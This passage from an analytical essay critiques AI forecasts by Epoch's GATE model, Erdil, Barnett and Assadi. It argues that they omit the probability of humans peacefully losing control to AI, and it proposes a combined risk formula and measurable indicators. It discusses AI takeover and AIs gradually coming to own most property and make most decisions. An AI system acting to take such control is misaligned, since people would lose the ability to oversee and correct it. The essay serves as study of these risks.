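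They do defend the planner as a possibly reasonable forecast if the most important markets are competitive. This is a fair argument about growth, because under textbook conditions competitive markets can produce as efficiently as a planner would. But their output could go to eight billion people or to a thousand, depending on who owned what at the start.

Suppose output grows from 100 to 10,000 and half of it always goes to consumption. In *GATE*, human consumption would rise from 50 to 5,000. If AIs took 99% of that 5,000, humans would still have 50, and a graph of total output would look the same. Epoch could let users explore this by adding AI consumption to the rule above. The model already has an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research, as private companies do when rivals can copy their discoveries, and a similar setting could make the planner undervalue people.

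### Forecasts of dates and growth rates

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave around a 30% chance that it would take only ten. To make this forecast, he first estimated how much money such an AI would earn. Pay is about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of pay, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. He put the worldwide figure at about $20 trillion.

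He then used Nvidia's revenue to estimate when AI might earn that much. If the revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but if it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between. He also checked the date by comparing computers with brains. He calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He took this as a natural point for AI's work to overtake human work in economic importance.

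So Erdil's forecast gives a date for something very close to relative disempowerment. Income from remote work is about 28% of US GDP (60% of 46%), and by that date machines could do all of this work. But he doesn't discuss what people would live on or who would make decisions afterwards. He also doesn't define a bad outcome or estimate the probability of either a takeover or a peaceful loss of control. These omissions limit what his article covers, but they aren't mistakes, because he doesn't claim in it that the result would be good.

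In their podcast discussion, Erdil and Barnett mostly measured AI's impact by economic growth. Erdil's median estimate was that a few years of growth above 5% were about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would cause it. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years whether humans or AIs decide what to produce, so a growth forecast alone doesn't show which of them would be deciding.

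Unlike Erdil's article, the discussion addressed human control. Barnett said it was unclear what people meant by keeping the future under human control, since people who kept upgrading their minds and bodies might soon stop being human in any traditional sense. Erdil said that a world shaped by preferences like those of current AI models didn't look bad to him. He also suggested that if civilisation became powerful enough, it might suffice for a small part of the world to keep a person's values going. Barnett compared this to subsistence farming, which survives in a few places although most of the world has abandoned it.

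That is roughly what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment, but Erdil and Barnett present it as something a person might accept, for the moral reasons discussed in the previous section. Their growth forecasts would therefore not change if they became more confident that humans would lose control.

Erdil and Barnett argue against predictions of a violent disaster. Erdil said a great power could easily attack Guatemala or North Sentinel Island but would gain too little from doing so. The islanders run their own affairs, which some humans might not be able to do in a fully automated economy. But the islanders have no say in anything beyond their island, including the Indian laws that keep visitors away.

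Barnett came closer to forecasting a loss for humans when he estimated the chance, described earlier, that wages fall below subsistence. But his estimate is about pay, so we can infer little from it about how much control people would have.

### What Assadi's risk figure leaves out

When Filan asked how likely "something like extinction or human slavery" would be if AIs had property rights, Assadi said perhaps 5% to 10%, and maybe twice that if they didn't. Most of that risk came from one AI or group of AIs suddenly getting far ahead, a case in which he accepts that his argument fails.

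Assadi's figure covers only extinction and slavery, because Filan asked only about those. In most of the other 90% to 95% of futures, Assadi expects AIs to come to own most of the economy, though someone who heard only the figure might assume that humans stay in charge.

The figure also excludes some violent outcomes. Assadi told Filan that if people denied AIs all rights and ended up at war with them, humans might lose much of their property, as the Cherokee did, but keep some of it. His estimate would not include an outcome in which AIs defeated humans and took half their land, unless the AIs also enslaved or killed the humans.

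For contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) classes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment as existential outcomes. It includes disempowerment even if people remain numerous and prosperous. It gives no probability for any of the three.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What counts as a bad outcome | Would a peaceful loss of control register? | Treatment |
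|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Growth and automation under assumptions the user chooses | Less consumption for an average household | No, because people receive all output | Omitted |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work in about 20 years | None defined | No | Omitted |
| Erdil and Barnett | Growth above 5% in about 35 years (Erdil) or 10 to 15 (Barnett) | Mainly violent conflict | They discuss it, but doubt that it would be bad | Judged largely harmless |
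| Assadi, interviewed by Filan | AIs control most property | Extinction or slavery | He expects much of it, but his risk figure excludes it | Predicted, but not counted as a disaster |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | No numerical forecast | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | Yes, if it is permanent | Counted |

### How much the omission could matter

A forecast that counted both kinds of loss would add them like this:

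total risk = P(takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(loss of control given no takeover)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 5%, and that if there is no takeover, the chance that humans lose control anyway is 40%. The total chance that humans lose control is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%. A forecaster who agreed with both numbers but reported only the chance of a takeover would tell the public 5%.

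If the second probability were 1%, the total would be about 6%, and leaving out the second term would hardly matter. At 10%, the total would be 14.5%, nearly three times the risk of takeover alone. A forecaster can reasonably ignore the second term if she thinks it is close to zero, but she needs to tell her readers that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation, which separates futures that include a global catastrophe from those that don't. It notes that a forecaster can leave out the futures without a catastrophe only by explicitly assuming that the risk in them is zero.

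The second term also affects which precautions look worthwhile. With the invented numbers above, preventing every takeover would reduce the total only from 43% to 40%, because humans would still lose control peacefully in 40% of the futures where a takeover was prevented. Halving the chance of a peaceful loss of control, from 40% to 20%, would reduce the total to 24%.

A policy could even reduce one risk and increase the other. Assadi's figures for extinction or slavery can serve as a rough stand-in for takeover. Suppose property rights for AIs lower this risk from 10% to 5%. If the chance of a peaceful loss of control when there is no takeover stays at 40%, the total risk falls from 46% to 43%. If owning property helps AIs gain influence and raises that chance to 50%, the total rises to 52.5%. Assadi could reply that AIs will end up with most property whatever people do, so his proposal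 wouldn't make a peaceful loss of control more likely. That may be right, but his risk figures don't show whether it is.

Adding the probabilities also gives a comfortable loss of control the same weight as a takeover. Someone who thinks the loss of control is half as bad might count half of its probability, which gives 24% instead of 43%. Someone who thinks it is harmless would stay at 5%. Forecasters could avoid this argument by publishing the two probabilities separately, so that readers could apply their own values.

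### Is it reasonable to leave it out?

Epoch's *GATE* describes its planner as a benchmark for an economy with few market frictions. Economists who model growth don't have to forecast politics, and the model may be useful for studying how quickly investment in AI could raise output. But its graphs of consumption show how rich people could become if those in charge wanted to enrich them, and are not evidence that anyone in charge would want to.

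Forecasters can also say that nobody has a reliable estimate of the second probability. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" in their summary, without giving a number. Critch's estimate covers only futures in which humanity also dies out. The 40% used above is not based on any evidence.

Still, forecasters often give numbers when the evidence is poor, as Erdil did for a sudden acceleration in AI software. A forecaster who thought the chance of a peaceful loss of control was somewhere between 5% and 60% could say so, and even that wide range would be more informative than a total in which the chance is implicitly zero.

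The vagueness of the concept is harder to deal with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tries to define human agency on a scale from 0, where humans have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. To score well, people need a practical way to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't need to supervise every machine.

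According to the paper, its scale is uncalibrated and doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. Suppose a hundred people fully control all the world's AIs and everybody else controls nothing. Two forecasters who both expect this future might still score it differently, one close to 1 because humans run everything and the other close to 0 because almost no humans have any control.

The paper is more helpful when it separates the influence people have now from the chance that they will avoid losing it for good. Germans under Allied occupation in 1946 had very little say over their government, but West Germans voted in national elections three years later. Conversely, a country's people might still settle every important question by vote but become less likely to keep that influence because the country had closed the last courses that taught people to run the power grid without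 AI.

Even with a perfect scale, no one could check a forecast of permanent loss. If humans had no influence in 2050, they might regain it in 2080. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Forecasters therefore need outcomes they can measure by a fixed date.

### What a forecast could report

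Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for the economy, culture and the state. They accept that nobody has an outside standard for how well a whole society serves people, and they leave open where the tipping points are. The table below lists some of their measures with evidence from earlier sections. The last column lists findings that could count against their argument if AI were already doing most of the work.

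| Measure | Evidence so far | Reading that would count against the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's and AI's shares of GDP | Labour receives about 60% in the US, but the usual figures don't separate AI from other capital | Labour's share falls a long way, and people's influence over policy doesn't |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | No general figure, though one software company labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored | Owners regularly overrule AI, and their companies survive |
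| Spending by AIs without human supervision | Companies would have to disclose it | It stays small, or people can easily stop it |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by humans | About 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, but this counts pages rather than readers | AI makes most content, and human taste still decides what succeeds |
| AI's ability to influence people | AI beat elite debaters in text conversations | Rival AIs cancel each other out, and people's views don't drift in one direction |
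| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can analyse published laws | AI drafts most laws, and ordinary people can still understand and challenge them |
| Effect of democratic decisions on policy | Researchers can compare votes and polls with the laws that follow | The connection stays strong in states that live on AI revenue |

Some of these indicators measure how much institutions need people, and others measure how well institutions respond to people. Forecasters need both kinds, because the critique predicts that institutions will become less responsive after they come to need people less. A fall in labour's share of income to 20% would show only that institutions needed workers less. Responsive elections in 2026 don't refute the critique, because most working-age adults still have jobs and governments still rely on their taxes.

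The best evidence against gradual disempowerment would come from a place where AI had replaced most human work and people had kept their influence. Suppose labour's share of income in one country fell from 60% to 20%, and ten years later voters still got the laws they wanted about as often as before. They had also voted to remove AI from an important public service, and the government had done it. That would be strong evidence that people can deliberately steer society without the pressure they exert when their work is needed.

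Critics would have to agree in advance on the ten years, or on some other delay. Otherwise they could always say that institutions were still serving people out of habit and would soon stop. Good economic figures alone wouldn't count against the critique, since a boom could hide a loss of influence. But if no measurement could count against it, the critique would make no testable predictions.

Forecasters could start with conditional questions, such as whether Congress will pass at least as many of the policies that most voters support as it did in the 2020s if labour's share of US income is below 30% in 2045. Barnett might say 80% and Kulveit 30%, which would be a useful disagreement even if they defined disempowerment differently. The answers would replace part of a guess with something that events could prove wrong, though they would not add up to the missing probability in the formula.

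Questions about recovery would be especially useful, because a society can test its ability to take back control before it needs to. A city could switch off the AI that runs its water supply, let human engineers take over for a week, and then publish how many homes still had water.
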